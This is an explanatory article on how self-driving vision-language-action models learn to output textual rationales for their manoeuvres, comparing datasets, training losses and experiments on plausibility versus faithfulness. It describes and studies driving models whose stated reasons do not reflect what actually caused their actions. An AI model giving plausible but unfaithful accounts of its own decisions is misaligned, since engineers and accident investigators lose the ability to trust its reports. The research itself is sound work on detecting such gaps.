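# Training driving models on human explanations: plausible and informative rationales

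## What a driving rationale is and what it should tell

A driving rationale is the text that a self-driving model outputs as the reason for its manoeuvre. When a car stops at a junction, for example, the passenger's screen might show "because the light is red". *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first models that could do this, and the red-light explanation is one of the paper's examples. Many newer driving models output a rationale along with their planned path. Most learned to do so from explanations that people or language models wrote about recorded drives, and researchers disagree about what such explanations teach.

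A passenger, an engineer and an accident investigator need different things from the line about the red light. The passenger mostly wants to know that the stop is deliberate and that the car will move again on green, so a true remark about the junction will usually do. The engineer wants to know how the model will behave at the next junction. If the light had no effect and the model stopped only because the car was already slowing down, the model may one day drive through a red light, and she would like to know that beforehand. The investigator arrives after a crash and wants to know whether the car would have stopped here if the light had been green.

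*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test set of causal questions about driving scenes, sorts its questions by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association questions are about what occurs together, such as red lights and stopped cars. Intervention questions are about what would change if someone changed the light. Counterfactual questions are about whether the car would still have done what it did if the light had been different. An association is often enough for the passenger, but the engineer needs the answer to an intervention question and the investigator needs the answer to a counterfactual one. A sentence that correctly describes an association can be wrong as an answer to either of those questions.

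### From camera frames to text and trajectory

The driving models discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and text and output language and a planned path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into a backbone, a large pretrained network for images and text, and an action head, which turns the backbone's internal state into driving actions.

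The inputs are frames from one or more cameras, the ego history (the car's own recent positions and speeds) and often a navigation instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". An encoder converts the images into tokens, units that the backbone can process in one sequence with words. The backbone then generates the rationale token by token. The trajectory, the planned path over the next few seconds, comes last. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that plans about six seconds ahead at ten points per second. A conventional controller can then steer and brake the car to follow the path.

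Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write this order down compactly. Call everything the model receives about the scene $x$, the rationale $c$ and the trajectory $a$. The model samples

$$c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p_\theta(a \mid c, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Note that $x$ appears again in the expression for the trajectory. The planner has the text, and it also has the cameras and the ego history, so nothing in the design stops the network from ignoring the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe a stricter ideal in which each step of the reasoning depends only on the step before it, and the trajectory depends only on the last one. In such a model, overwriting "keep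 lane" with "turn right" would have to produce a path that turns right. The four models that Manalu and colleagues tested all keep the direct route from the scene to the trajectory.

Designs also differ in when the text appears and in whether it can reach the planner at all:

| Model | Place of the text | Route from text to trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | before the trajectory | the model generates its driving tokens in the same sequence, right after the text |
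| Alpamayo-R1 | before the trajectory | a separate path generator reads the backbone's internal state for images, ego history and text |
| ORION | before the trajectory | indirect: the planner reads one summary vector from the language model, and does not read the text |
| OmniDrive | beside the trajectory | none: the planning head does not take the text as input |
| Kim and colleagues' model | after the driving command | none: the text generator takes the finished command as one of its inputs |

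The arrangement at the bottom of the table used to be the usual one. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, early systems had a language model narrate the scene while a conventional controller drove, and only later designs put language into the planning loop.

### Plausible, faithful, informative

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Applied to driving, a rationale is plausible if it convinces a person or an automatic grader who looks at the scene and the manoeuvre, and faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the manoeuvre.

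At the junction, a plausible rationale can misstate why the car stopped. Suppose the car is second in the queue. The cameras show a red light and a van braking in front, and the ego history shows that the car has been losing speed for two seconds. Suppose the model has learned from its training data that cars which are slowing down tend to keep slowing down, and that this regularity alone produced the stop. The model outputs "because the light is red". This is plausible, since the light is red, traffic law requires a stop, and a driving instructor would accept the explanation, but it is false because the light did not cause the stop. An engineer could discover this by editing the light to green in the same frames and finding that the car still stops, or by substituting an ego history of steady speed and finding that the car drives on towards the van.

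A careful human labeller might also object to the sentence for a different reason. Alpamayo-R1's labelling rules give the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, priority over a red light when the labelled car is not first in the queue. This rule produces better descriptions of why a sensible driver would stop, but they would still be untrue of a model that was basing its decision on its own speed.

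Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. The accident investigator is in much the same position. They also discussed a kind of system directly relevant to driving, in which a component learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. They argued that such a system offers plausibility but "no faithfulness guarantee".

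Kim and colleagues had made a similar distinction for cars two years earlier. They called an explanation "introspective" if it rests on the system's internal state, and a "rationalization" if it justifies the behaviour after the fact. In their view, a rationalization can help users accept the car but is less useful for predicting what it will do. They built versions of both kinds around a driving network with an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the image. In the introspective versions, the text generator's attention had to follow this map, while in the rationalizing version it could fall anywhere in the image. In one clip, the driving network's attention was on the car in front, and the introspective versions generated text saying that this car was moving slowly. The rationalizing version did not mention this and generated "because it's turning to the right".

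This demonstration is nice but limited. Kim and colleagues pointed out that a region with high attention may have no causal effect on the driving. When human judges rated explanations for 250 clips, they accepted 64.0% of the rationalizations, against 66.0% and 62.4% for the two introspective versions. The better introspective version was ahead of the rationalizations by five clips. People who see only the scene and the sentence have little basis for telling which kind of explanation they are reading.

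A post-hoc rationalization here means a reason composed to fit a decision that the model made on other grounds. The order of the outputs does not determine whether a text is a post-hoc rationalization. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that producing the action and rationale in the same forward pass (one run through the network) "eliminates potential mismatches". This seems doubtful, since two outputs of one network can draw on different parts of the input. Producing the text before the trajectory does not guarantee that the model uses the text either. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning can be consistent at every step and match the trajectory exactly, even though the model computes the trajectory without using the text.

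Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any short explanation of a large network leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the indirect tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results.

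For the engineer, informativeness is a more practical property. A rationale is informative if it helps a reader predict what the model will do when the scene changes, beyond what the scene and the manoeuvre already show. The idea comes from forward simulation, a test Jacovi and Goldberg describe in which people who see only the input and the explanation try to guess the model's decision. For a car, one would show two groups of readers the same stop at the same junction, give only one group the rationale, and ask both what the car will do if the light turns green or the van disappears. If 60% of the answers are right without the rationale and 61% with it, the rationale is barely informative.

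"Because the light is red" tells most readers little at an ordinary junction, even when it is faithful, because they would have guessed it. "Because the van is braking; no traffic light detected" would be far more useful to the engineer, though it would alarm the passenger. A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

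### How training shapes the text

Supervised fine-tuning takes a pretrained backbone and trains it to reproduce stored examples word by word. Each example holds a scene $x$, a reference rationale $c^*$ (the explanation in the dataset) and the path $a^*$ that the recorded car took. The model receives the scene and the opening words of the reference rationale, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "because the light is", the training step adjusts the weights so that "red" becomes more probable. Summed over the example, the quantity that training makes smaller is

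$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(c^* \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(a^* \mid c^*, x).$$

The part with $c^*$ before the bar measures how improbable the human text is under the model, and the part with $a^*$ before the bar does the same for the recorded path.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several rationales and paths for one scene, a scoring rule gives each a reward $r_i$, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If four outputs score 5, 3, 3 and 1, their mean is 3 and their advantages $A_i = r_i - \bar r$ are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The variant in *Alpamayo-R1*, a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each output a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta A_i)$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply training favours high-scoring outputs. With $\beta = 1$, the best output gets about 78% of the weight and the worst about 1%. A penalty term, the KL divergence, grows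 as the model drifts from the version that entered this stage, which helps limit how far training pushes it toward a flawed score.

People are too slow to read millions of samples, so developers use a grader, a metric or model that scores rationales automatically. Older graders count the words that a rationale shares with the reference rationale. Newer ones are language models that compare the two texts and return a mark, for instance from 0 to 5. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, and that comparison with human labels tends to do the same, because the labels express what the model *should* have done. A grader that has only the scene, the manoeuvre and a reference rationale has the same problem. It can detect that a rationale cites a red light when the light is green, but not that the light had no effect on the model's decision.

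Plausibility pressure is training that rewards a rationale for being plausible, regardless of what caused the car's action. The term covers both imitation and grading, and it doesn't imply that anyone wants to deceive. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. A training objective is literally an incentive of this kind.

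### Two expectations

Does training on human explanations, then, teach a model to report what moved the car, or to write what a person would find convincing?

Developers tend to expect explanations to direct the model to the right causes. *UniUGP* (2025), which trains a driving model on step-by-step justifications of recorded manoeuvres, states the hope that the model will understand why an action is necessary for safety, as well as recognise which action the driver took. This is plausible because the network has to find the traffic light in the image to predict the word "red", and once its internal state represents the light, the planner can use it too. Some results are consistent with this. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 12% smaller planning error in difficult scenes for a model trained on rationales and trajectories than for one trained on trajectories alone. But Foutter and colleagues call reasoning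 "functional" when it improves performance and "faithful" when it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so better driving alone does not show that a model's rationales are faithful.

The rival expectation is that explanations teach the model only to sound right. On this view, the network learns to look at a junction and write about it as an annotator would, while the trajectory follows whatever cues best predict the recorded path, including the car's own speed. Manalu and colleagues edited the rationales of four models before the planner read them. On average, edits that changed the stated decision or its reason moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so a fifth is still some effect, and the model that reached this figure does seem to use its text. For two of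 the other models, the presence of text mattered more than its content.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found that in rare and difficult scenes, the actions described in the text disagreed with those in the trajectory in 50 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Where they disagreed, the text usually described the better manoeuvre, so it was decent driving advice even though it did not accurately describe what the car was about to do.

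Both expectations could be right about the same model. Learning to write about red lights may improve its detection of them and so its braking, while the particular sentence on the passenger's screen is still a post-hoc rationalization. Driving scores and well-written rationales are compatible with either expectation. Telling them apart requires an intervention test, which changes the light, the ego history or the rationale itself and records how the trajectory responds.

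## Collecting explanations: what annotators can and cannot know

An intervention test needs a trained model, and somebody must first write the explanations that the model will learn from. For the stop at the junction, with its red light and braking van, a dataset might pair a video of a person driving with the sentence "because the light is red". What a model can learn from that sentence depends on who wrote it, what they could see, and whose decision they were explaining. Writers and their view of the scene differ a lot between datasets. The decision is nearly always that of the person who drove the recorded car, and never that of the model that learns from the label, because that model had not been trained yet.

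### Crowd workers as driving instructors

Kim and colleagues trained their models on a dataset they built themselves, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), which many later projects have reused. They took dashcam videos of human driving, about 40 seconds each, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to know US driving rules and pass a qualification test. Each worker watched a video, imagined being a driving instructor, and noted what the driver was doing, when each action began and ended, and why the driver did it. Workers typed the action in one text box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and the reason in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"), because trials had shown that workers understood the task better with two boxes. The dataset contains 6,984 videos, or 77 hours of driving, with about 26,000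 actions and a reason for each.

The workers could pause the video, rewind it and skip ahead. If a car slowed for no visible reason, a puzzled worker could keep watching, see a pedestrian step out from behind a truck, and go back to write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. The driver may have slowed for something else. The instructor's role has a similar effect, because an instructor thinks about whether braking was right. When a driver braked because he misread a sign, a worker would probably still give a sensible reason for it if one was visible in the scene.

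Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their labels were post-hoc rationalizations, since observers wrote them and not the drivers. They also said that it was impossible to obtain human explanations of what the driving network was "thinking". They defended the labels by arguing that visible evidence usually accounts for what drivers do, as when a right-turn sign explains a right turn even if nobody knows the driver's exact thoughts. This seems fair for ordinary driving, but the driver in a particular video can be an exception without anyone noticing.

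### How much of a reason is stock

Two workers independently annotated each of 998 videos, so Kim and colleagues could measure how far people agree. They used CIDEr, a score that counts the word sequences two texts share and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. Scores can go well above 100. They compared only annotations whose marked intervals overlapped for more than half of the time the two covered together.

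| Texts compared | Two workers, same video | Baseline | Baseline as share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 142.60 | 39.40 (random choice) | 28% |
| Reasons | 97.49 | 28.39 (random choice) | 29% |
| Reasons, where both workers described the action identically | 200.72 | 136.72 (from another video with the same action) | 68% |

The bottom row covers 165 clips for which both workers wrote exactly the same action, such as "the car slows down". Their reasons scored 200.72 against each other. When Kim and colleagues replaced one of the two reasons with one from a different video in which a car did the same thing, the score was still 136.72. So a stock reason, written by someone who had never seen the clip, scores about 68% as high as a reason from a second person who watched it.

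Kim and colleagues took these figures as evidence that annotators agree and that their reasons are relevant to the scene. They are right, because the remaining 32% must come from something in the video. But anyone who knows the action and what people usually write about it could get most of the score. Cars slow down for red lights, stop signs and traffic, and a guess from that short list often shares wording with the true explanation.

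The 68% figure probably overstates the problem for the dataset as a whole. Identical descriptions are most likely for common actions, where stock reasons do best, and CIDEr scores rise with shared phrasing as well as shared content. Some BDD-X reasons are also very specific. One worker wrote that a car pulled over "to avoid a large pothole on the right", which nobody would guess from the action. Still, "light" and its variants occur 6,116 times in the reasons, about once for every four actions, while "pedestrian" occurs 649 times.

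A later analysis of the wording supports the same conclusion. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 16,392 BDD-X explanations, with action and reason joined into one text averaging 13.8 words. They used a group of GPT models to sort the texts into 32 kinds of driving situation, and found that the sentences use a limited set of grammatical patterns. They consider this regularity useful because a system that follows the same patterns could produce explanations that feel familiar to its users. Familiarity is a reasonable aim for an interface, and it is also a good description of plausibility. At one point they describe human explanations as drivers or annotators talking about "their own decisions while driving", although the BDD-X annotators were describing someone else's driving.

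High agreement between annotators also would not show whether they had given the driver's reason or their own. Two annotators who see the same red light and know the same traffic rules will tend to write the same explanation, and both will be wrong if the driver stopped to let a friend out.

### Drivers who talk at the wheel

The obvious remedy is to ask the driver. Kim and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect reasons from drivers for all their actions, but five years later the London company Wayve did something close. In a September 2023 press release, it announced LINGO-1, a model trained on recordings of expert drivers "commentating as they drive". According to The Decoder, the data combined images, voice and driving actions from trips around London.

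A driver knows things that no dashcam shows, such as that she intends to turn left after the junction, has just seen a cyclist in her mirror, or is giving the van extra room because it has been swerving. She also speaks before she knows how the scene will end, so she can't explain an action by a later event, as a BDD-X worker could. Live commentary is therefore clearly the better source for studying how people drive.

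Practised drivers do many things before they have put them into words, so some of what they say while driving is probably reconstruction too, though much fresher than an explanation given afterwards. The driver also has to choose what to mention while most of her attention is on the road.

Suppose all this went perfectly, and the driver at the junction truthfully said "I'm slowing for the van, I haven't looked at the light". A network trained on the clip could still learn to stop based on the red light or the car's falling speed. The driver's explanation would then be wrong about why the network stops. More honest or more observant drivers would not help, because the driver made no mistake.

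Some of the coverage of LINGO-1 blurred this difference. Fortune (2023) described a system that would explain to drivers how its AI is "thinking". The headline of S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator* is more exact, because "open-loop" means the model's output did not feed back into the driving. If someone asks such a commentator "Why did you slow down?", it can answer from the video, much as a passenger would. Wayve claimed in its release that LINGO-1 can explain the reasoning behind driving actions, but it proposed a more modest use for the answers, which was to let engineers evaluate how well the model understands a scene. The Decoder reports Wayve's estimate that LINGO-1 reached 60% of the accuracy of human drivers. Even if it matched human accuracy, engineers would still not know whether its comments describe the system that plans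 the path.

### Answers to prepared questions

Question-answer datasets collect many short answers about each scene, but only some are reasons. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Wayve researchers built from 28,000 four-second clips, with about 420,000 question-answer pairs. For the part about driving behaviour, Wayve's driving operators went through recorded sessions and labelled moments when the car braked, accelerated, turned or changed lanes. They wrote brief notes, such as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The researchers added data on speed, steering, weather and detected objects, and gave all this as text to the language model GPT-3.5, together with sample questions and hints about the expected answers. GPT-3.5 then rephrased and extended the questions and answered them, producing about eleven pairs per clip for this part.

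Marcu and colleagues advertise driving reasoning "from the drivers directly". The operators' notes come closest to that, but the human part of an explanation may be only nine words long, and GPT-3.5 composed the sentences the model learns to reproduce. The example also contains the word "should", so it records what a driver ought to do at a zebra crossing. That is usually also what the driver did and why, but the note doesn't distinguish the cases where these differ.

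The other part of LingoQA focuses on what is visible. Annotators captioned three half-hour drives second by second under about 15 headings, including the driver's actions, justifications and attention. GPT-4 turned the captions into questions and answers, about 43 for each clip. More than 150,000 pairs therefore come from ninety minutes of driving. This is efficient, but the number of pairs is not a count of independent human judgements.

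More than 20 in-house labellers answered the 500 questions in the test set. Two labellers answered each question, and two more answered it if the first two disagreed. The researchers then kept the meaning that most of the labellers had given. A majority vote is a good way to remove mistakes when the question is how many cyclists are ahead, but when the question is why the car is slowing down, it selects the reason that most observers find convincing, so the labelling procedure favours plausibility.

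LingoQA's questions about attention contain a similar slip. Marcu and colleagues introduce the benchmark as a test of whether models can explain what *they* are paying attention to, but in their list of skills, attention means what a driver *should* attend to in the situation. A labeller can answer only the question about the driver. The paper's stated limitations include not testing attention mechanisms or driving decisions.

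Stock answers can also succeed on LingoQA. When Marcu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the dataset without images, the benchmark's automatic grader still accepted 38.8% of its answers, compared with 60.8% for their best model with video and 96.6% for people. A model can therefore often produce an accepted answer just by learning how such questions are usually answered. These figures cover all kinds of questions, however, so they don't show how many reasons in particular a model can guess without seeing the scene.

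*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) collected human judgements in a more structured way. Half of its dataset uses nuScenes, an existing collection of street recordings from six cameras. Annotators with driving experience watched a whole clip, picked frames in which something was about to change, marked the objects that mattered, and answered questions that five experts had designed, most of which came with answer options. A typical question is what the car *could* do given a certain object, why, and how probable that is. The sample answer is to decelerate gradually to keep a safe distance, with high probability. This is a reason for a possible action, whether or not the driver took it.

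Inspectors checked a tenth of each batch and returned the whole batch if too many answers were wrong. The annotators wrote in Chinese, so the team then translated their answers into English, partly with GPT-3.5. The inspections catch an annotator who overlooks a truck, but they can't do much about an explanation like "to keep a safe distance", which fits almost any car that slows down behind another.

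The other half of DriveLM is the exception among these datasets because its driver is a program. Sima and colleagues wrote this rule-based driver, PDM-Lite, for the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite looks at every vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign and non-green light on its path, computes a target speed for each, and takes the lowest. Suppose the target speed is 4 metres per second for a red light and 1 for a braking van. The program slows to 1, and the van is the reason in a very strict sense, because removing it would raise the target to 4, whereas removing the light would leave the target at 1. The simulator records which rules fired, and templates turn these records into questions and answers.

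These labels can be faithful, and can even be used to answer the engineer's intervention question, but only for PDM-Lite. A network trained on them receives camera images instead of the simulator's complete list of objects, and it may learn to choose a speed without computing a minimum over target speeds. DriveLM-CARLA shows that a developer can get true explanations of a driver whose workings can be inspected, but those explanations are not necessarily true of a network that imitates the driver.

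### Naming the causes before seeing the outcome

NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels are the most careful attempt so far to make human-style explanations causal. *Alpamayo-R1* lists three faults in older datasets that the labels should avoid. Some explanations are vague about behaviour, such as advice to be cautious, which is compatible with nearly any path. Others are superficial and mention things that did not affect the decision, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Others show what the paper calls causal confusion and cite something that happened after the decision, because the annotator had seen the whole clip.

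The labelling procedure for human annotators runs as follows:

1. Choose a clip with a clear decision and a keyframe shortly before it, usually half a second before the car begins to change its behaviour.
2. Watch only the two seconds up to the keyframe and list everything that might influence the decision, such as other road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route.
3. Watch the next six seconds, discard the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and pick the first decision after the keyframe from a closed list. The list has seven options for speed, such as following the vehicle ahead or yielding, and eight for steering, such as changing lanes.
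4. Write the reason, using only causes from the list made in step 2, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

At the junction, an annotator would list the red light and the braking van before knowing what the car did. She would then see the car stop behind the van and choose "lead obstacle following". She would give the van as the reason because of the rule about immediate causes. If nothing on her list explained the stop, she would mark the cause as unobserved and briefly say why. BDD-X, by contrast, required a reason for every action.

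The closed list rules out explanations like "be cautious", and the order of steps keeps an annotator from citing a pedestrian who appears three seconds later. But she can still use hindsight to choose among the causes she listed. For example, she already knows that the car stopped behind the van when she decides which cause explains the stop.

A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20% of them. This is expensive, so people label or verify only about a tenth of the data, which would be roughly 70,000 segments in a dataset of 700,000 video segments. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest, using video at two frames per second and the car's path and speed. They are prompted to take causes from the two seconds of history and to use the later six seconds only to identify the decision.

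To check the machine labels, NVIDIA used GPT-5 again, with true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. On a set of 2,000 samples, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. This result calls for some caution because GPT-5 had helped to write the kind of text it was grading. Its verdicts matched those of human evaluators in 92% of cases, which is some reassurance, but the human evaluators could not know what the driver was thinking either. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that causes in complex scenes are ambiguous and that full agreement may not be a well-defined goal.

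The choice of keyframe also benefits the trained model. Sima and colleagues point out that a model can achieve small planning errors on existing benchmarks using the ego history alone, but that this history is less helpful when the driver's intention changes. Half a second before the car begins to slow, its recent speeds do not yet indicate the stop, so the model benefits more from using visual information about the van. But there are exceptions. When a car stops for a traffic light, the keyframe is the moment the light turns yellow or red if that comes later than the usual half-second mark. If the car was already slowing for another reason, its ego history can then indicate the stop.

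Even a perfect Chain of Causation label explains why the recorded driver acted, and that reason may depend on information the model lacks. NVIDIA trained models of different sizes on the same reasons and gave only some of them the planned route. Preparing for an exit may be the driver's actual reason for slowing, but a model without the route received no instruction to take the exit. The annotators' tool also shows a map-like view from above with the surrounding vehicles marked, whereas the models in these experiments had two forward-facing cameras. When a driver waits to change lanes because a car is alongside, the annotator can see that car and correctly names it as the cause. A model that never had the car in view must have learned to wait from something else, but its training still rewards it for writing that the lane was blocked.

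## Training by imitation: what the loss rewards

The loss in supervised fine-tuning compares the model's words with the annotator's and contains no term for what caused the driving action. A model can therefore learn to write that the lane was blocked even if it never had the neighbouring car in view.

### What a perfect imitator would write

Suppose that at one kind of junction 70% of annotators would explain a stop by the red light and 30% by the braking van. Let $q(c \mid x)$ be the probability that an annotator writes explanation $c$ about scene $x$. Averaged over the dataset, the text part of the loss is

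$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(c \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[H\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how much annotators vary in what they write, and it does not depend on the weights $\theta$. The KL divergence is zero when the model's distribution equals the annotators' and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each explanation as often as annotators do, which here means citing the light 70% of the time and the van 30%.

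Let $z$ be whatever inside the network produced the trajectory. The formula does not include $z$. Suppose the van alone makes this network stop at such junctions, and its text gives the van as the reason 99% of the time. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.2, compared with 0.61 for the 70/30 imitator. Training would therefore push the network towards citing the light for most of its stops, even though the van caused them.

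Some designs also give the text generator the action $a$. The best solution is then $q(c \mid x, a)$, which is what annotators write when they see that scene and action. The policy (the part of the system that chooses the action) can then influence the text, but only through what the car visibly does. If two policies take the same action in the same scene for different reasons, they get the same explanation.

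Models that generate the text and the path in one sequence have the same problem. Their loss also includes the trajectory term, $-\log p_\theta(a^* \mid c^*, x)$, which rewards the planner for using the rationale only if the rationale improves the path prediction. If the ego history predicts the path equally well without the rationale, a planner that ignores the text can reach the same minimum.

All this describes the optimum, which real networks don't reach. The optimum also determines only what the model outputs, not how it produces that output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which puts the network's own internal state into words, and a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person with only partial evidence would reach. The two produce the same text, and so have the same loss,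 on clips where annotators are right about the network, but the human simulator has the lower loss on clips where they are wrong. Imitation can therefore produce faithful rationales, but the loss does not reward faithfulness itself.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to fix unfaithful rationales by changing the labels. It treats the problem as a "supervision sourcing problem" and takes its labels from a rule-based planner, which returns a trajectory together with a record of its active constraints and safety checks. A fixed procedure turns that record into the reference rationale $c^*$. As with DriveLM's simulated driver, $c^*$ then contains the true cause of the planner's choice, but the loss still does not include the $z$ of the network that imitates the planner.

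### Two policies and one explainer

An invented example shows how far explanations that agree with annotators can be from the truth. A human driver stops in each of 100 clips. The annotators name the light whenever it is red, and otherwise name the stopped car ahead. Policy A reacts only to red lights, and policy B reacts only to stopped cars.

| Clips | Scene | Annotators name | Policy A | Policy B |
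|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | red light and stopped car | the light | stops | stops |
| 5 | red light, clear road | the light | stops | drives on |
| 5 | stopped car, no red light | the car | drives on | stops |

Each policy stops in 95 clips. A developer trains an explainer on the annotators' sentences, and it learns them perfectly. She then attaches it to both policies.

When A stops, the explainer names the light in all 95 clips, which matches the annotators and is the true cause every time. When B stops, the explainer names the light in the 90 clips that have both a light and a car, and the car in the five that have only a car. It again matches the annotators in all 95 clips, but it gives the true cause in only five. Any score that compares rationales with reference rationales is perfect for both A and B.

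An engineer would most like to understand the five clips in which B runs the red light. If the explainer works from the images alone, it outputs "because the light is red" while the car crosses the junction, and anyone watching would notice the contradiction. If it also takes the action as an input, it receives a combination that no annotator labelled, since the human driver stopped in all 100 clips. The loss does not determine its output there. It would probably give a reason that annotators gave for other clips of cars driving on, such as "because the road is clear", which happens to be B's true reason, or "because the light is green", which is false. With either kind of explainer, the engineer learns about the fault from the driving, since the 95 rationales for B's stops did not reveal it.

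A is no better a driver than B. In the five clips with only a stopped car, it drives on towards that car. Its rationales are accurate only because the annotators habitually name the light, which is what makes A stop. If they followed NVIDIA's rule about immediate causes, which puts the stopped car before the red light, they would name the car in 95 clips and the light in 5. By the same calculation, B's rationales would then name the true cause in all 95 of its stops and A's in 5 of 95, although neither policy has changed.

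If a policy stops because its own speed has been falling, the explainer would give the wrong reason for nearly every stop under either rule, because annotators hardly ever name that cause.

### Tying the text to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues tried to let the policy influence the text. Their controller took the last four video frames, along with the car's motion and navigation data. It computed an attention map over a 12 by 20 grid of image regions and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. Its loss was the squared error of these two predictions plus $\lambda_c H(\alpha^c)$, where $H(\alpha^c)$ is the entropy of the attention map. A larger $\lambda_c$ forces the controller to concentrate on fewer regions, which makes the map easier for a person to read.

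The explainer was a second network. It received the predicted acceleration and course change as well as image features, and it learned to reproduce the sentences that crowd workers had written about the videos. Kim and colleagues built it in three versions:

- Strongly tied: the explainer gets the image features already weighted by the controller's attention, so it has no separate view of the scene.
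- Weakly tied: the explainer has its own attention map $\alpha^e$, and a penalty $\lambda_a \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\alpha^c_t \,\|\, \alpha^e_t)$ pulls it towards the controller's.
- Untied: the explainer has its own map and no penalty.

The controller was trained first and then frozen while the explainer was trained, so training the explainer could not change what caused the controller's actions, as in the example of A and B.

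They scored the generated reasons with CIDEr-D, a variant of the word-sequence score they had used to compare annotators. The table shows these scores next to the controller's average error.

| | $\lambda_c = 0$ | $\lambda_c = 10$ | $\lambda_c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr-D, untied | 61.99 | not reported | not reported |
| CIDEr-D, strongly tied | 62.24 | 63.36 | 66.09 |
| CIDEr-D, weakly tied | 64.19 | 68.56 | 69.52 |
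| Acceleration error (m/s²) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 2.68 |
| Course error (degrees) | 6.06 | 6.10 | 6.17 |

The best tied version is 7.5 points ahead of the untied one, but the two differ in both the tie and the sparsity of the controller's attention. The untied explainer appears only with the unsparsified controller, where the strong tie adds 0.25 points and the weak tie adds 2.2. The rest of the gain comes as the attention gets sparser. Sparse attention may help mainly because the tie passes it on to the explainer, but that's hard to tell without an untied explainer on the sparse controllers.

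The controller behind the best explanations has a 17% larger acceleration error than the most accurate controller, and a 2% larger course error. At $\lambda_c = 1000$ the acceleration error more than doubles, to 5.02. Kim and colleagues acknowledged "some tension" between readable attention maps and control. Sparsifying the attention also changes the controller, so the explanations no longer describe the one the developer would otherwise have used.

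A higher CIDEr-D score means that the explanations are closer to what the crowd workers wrote. Kim and colleagues read it this way too, writing that biasing explanations towards the controller's state "improves their plausibility from a human perspective". The biasing probably helps because the controller learned from human driving, so its attention is a decent guide to the objects that people mention.

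Tying the explainer to the controller's attention probably also makes the text somewhat more faithful, since an explainer that receives only the controller's view is less likely to cite a pedestrian the controller never attended to. But it limits the explainer's evidence without changing the training target, so an explainer that knows the car is stopping can still score well by guessing that a traffic light is the reason. The attention map is also only a loose guide to what caused the controller's output. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier method that filters out attended regions with no effect on that output, which cut the highlighted pixels by about 60%, but they left its use for future work.

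### What 250 clips can show

The human ratings from this experiment, with 64.0% of untied explanations accepted against 66.0% for the weak tie and 62.4% for the strong one, look like evidence about tying. An explanation counted as accepted if at least two of three judges called it correct. For a rate of 64% on 250 clips, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{250}} \approx 0.030,$$

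or 3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 58% to 70% and contains all three results. If the ratings were independent, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. The observed differences from the untied version are 2.0 and 1.6 points.

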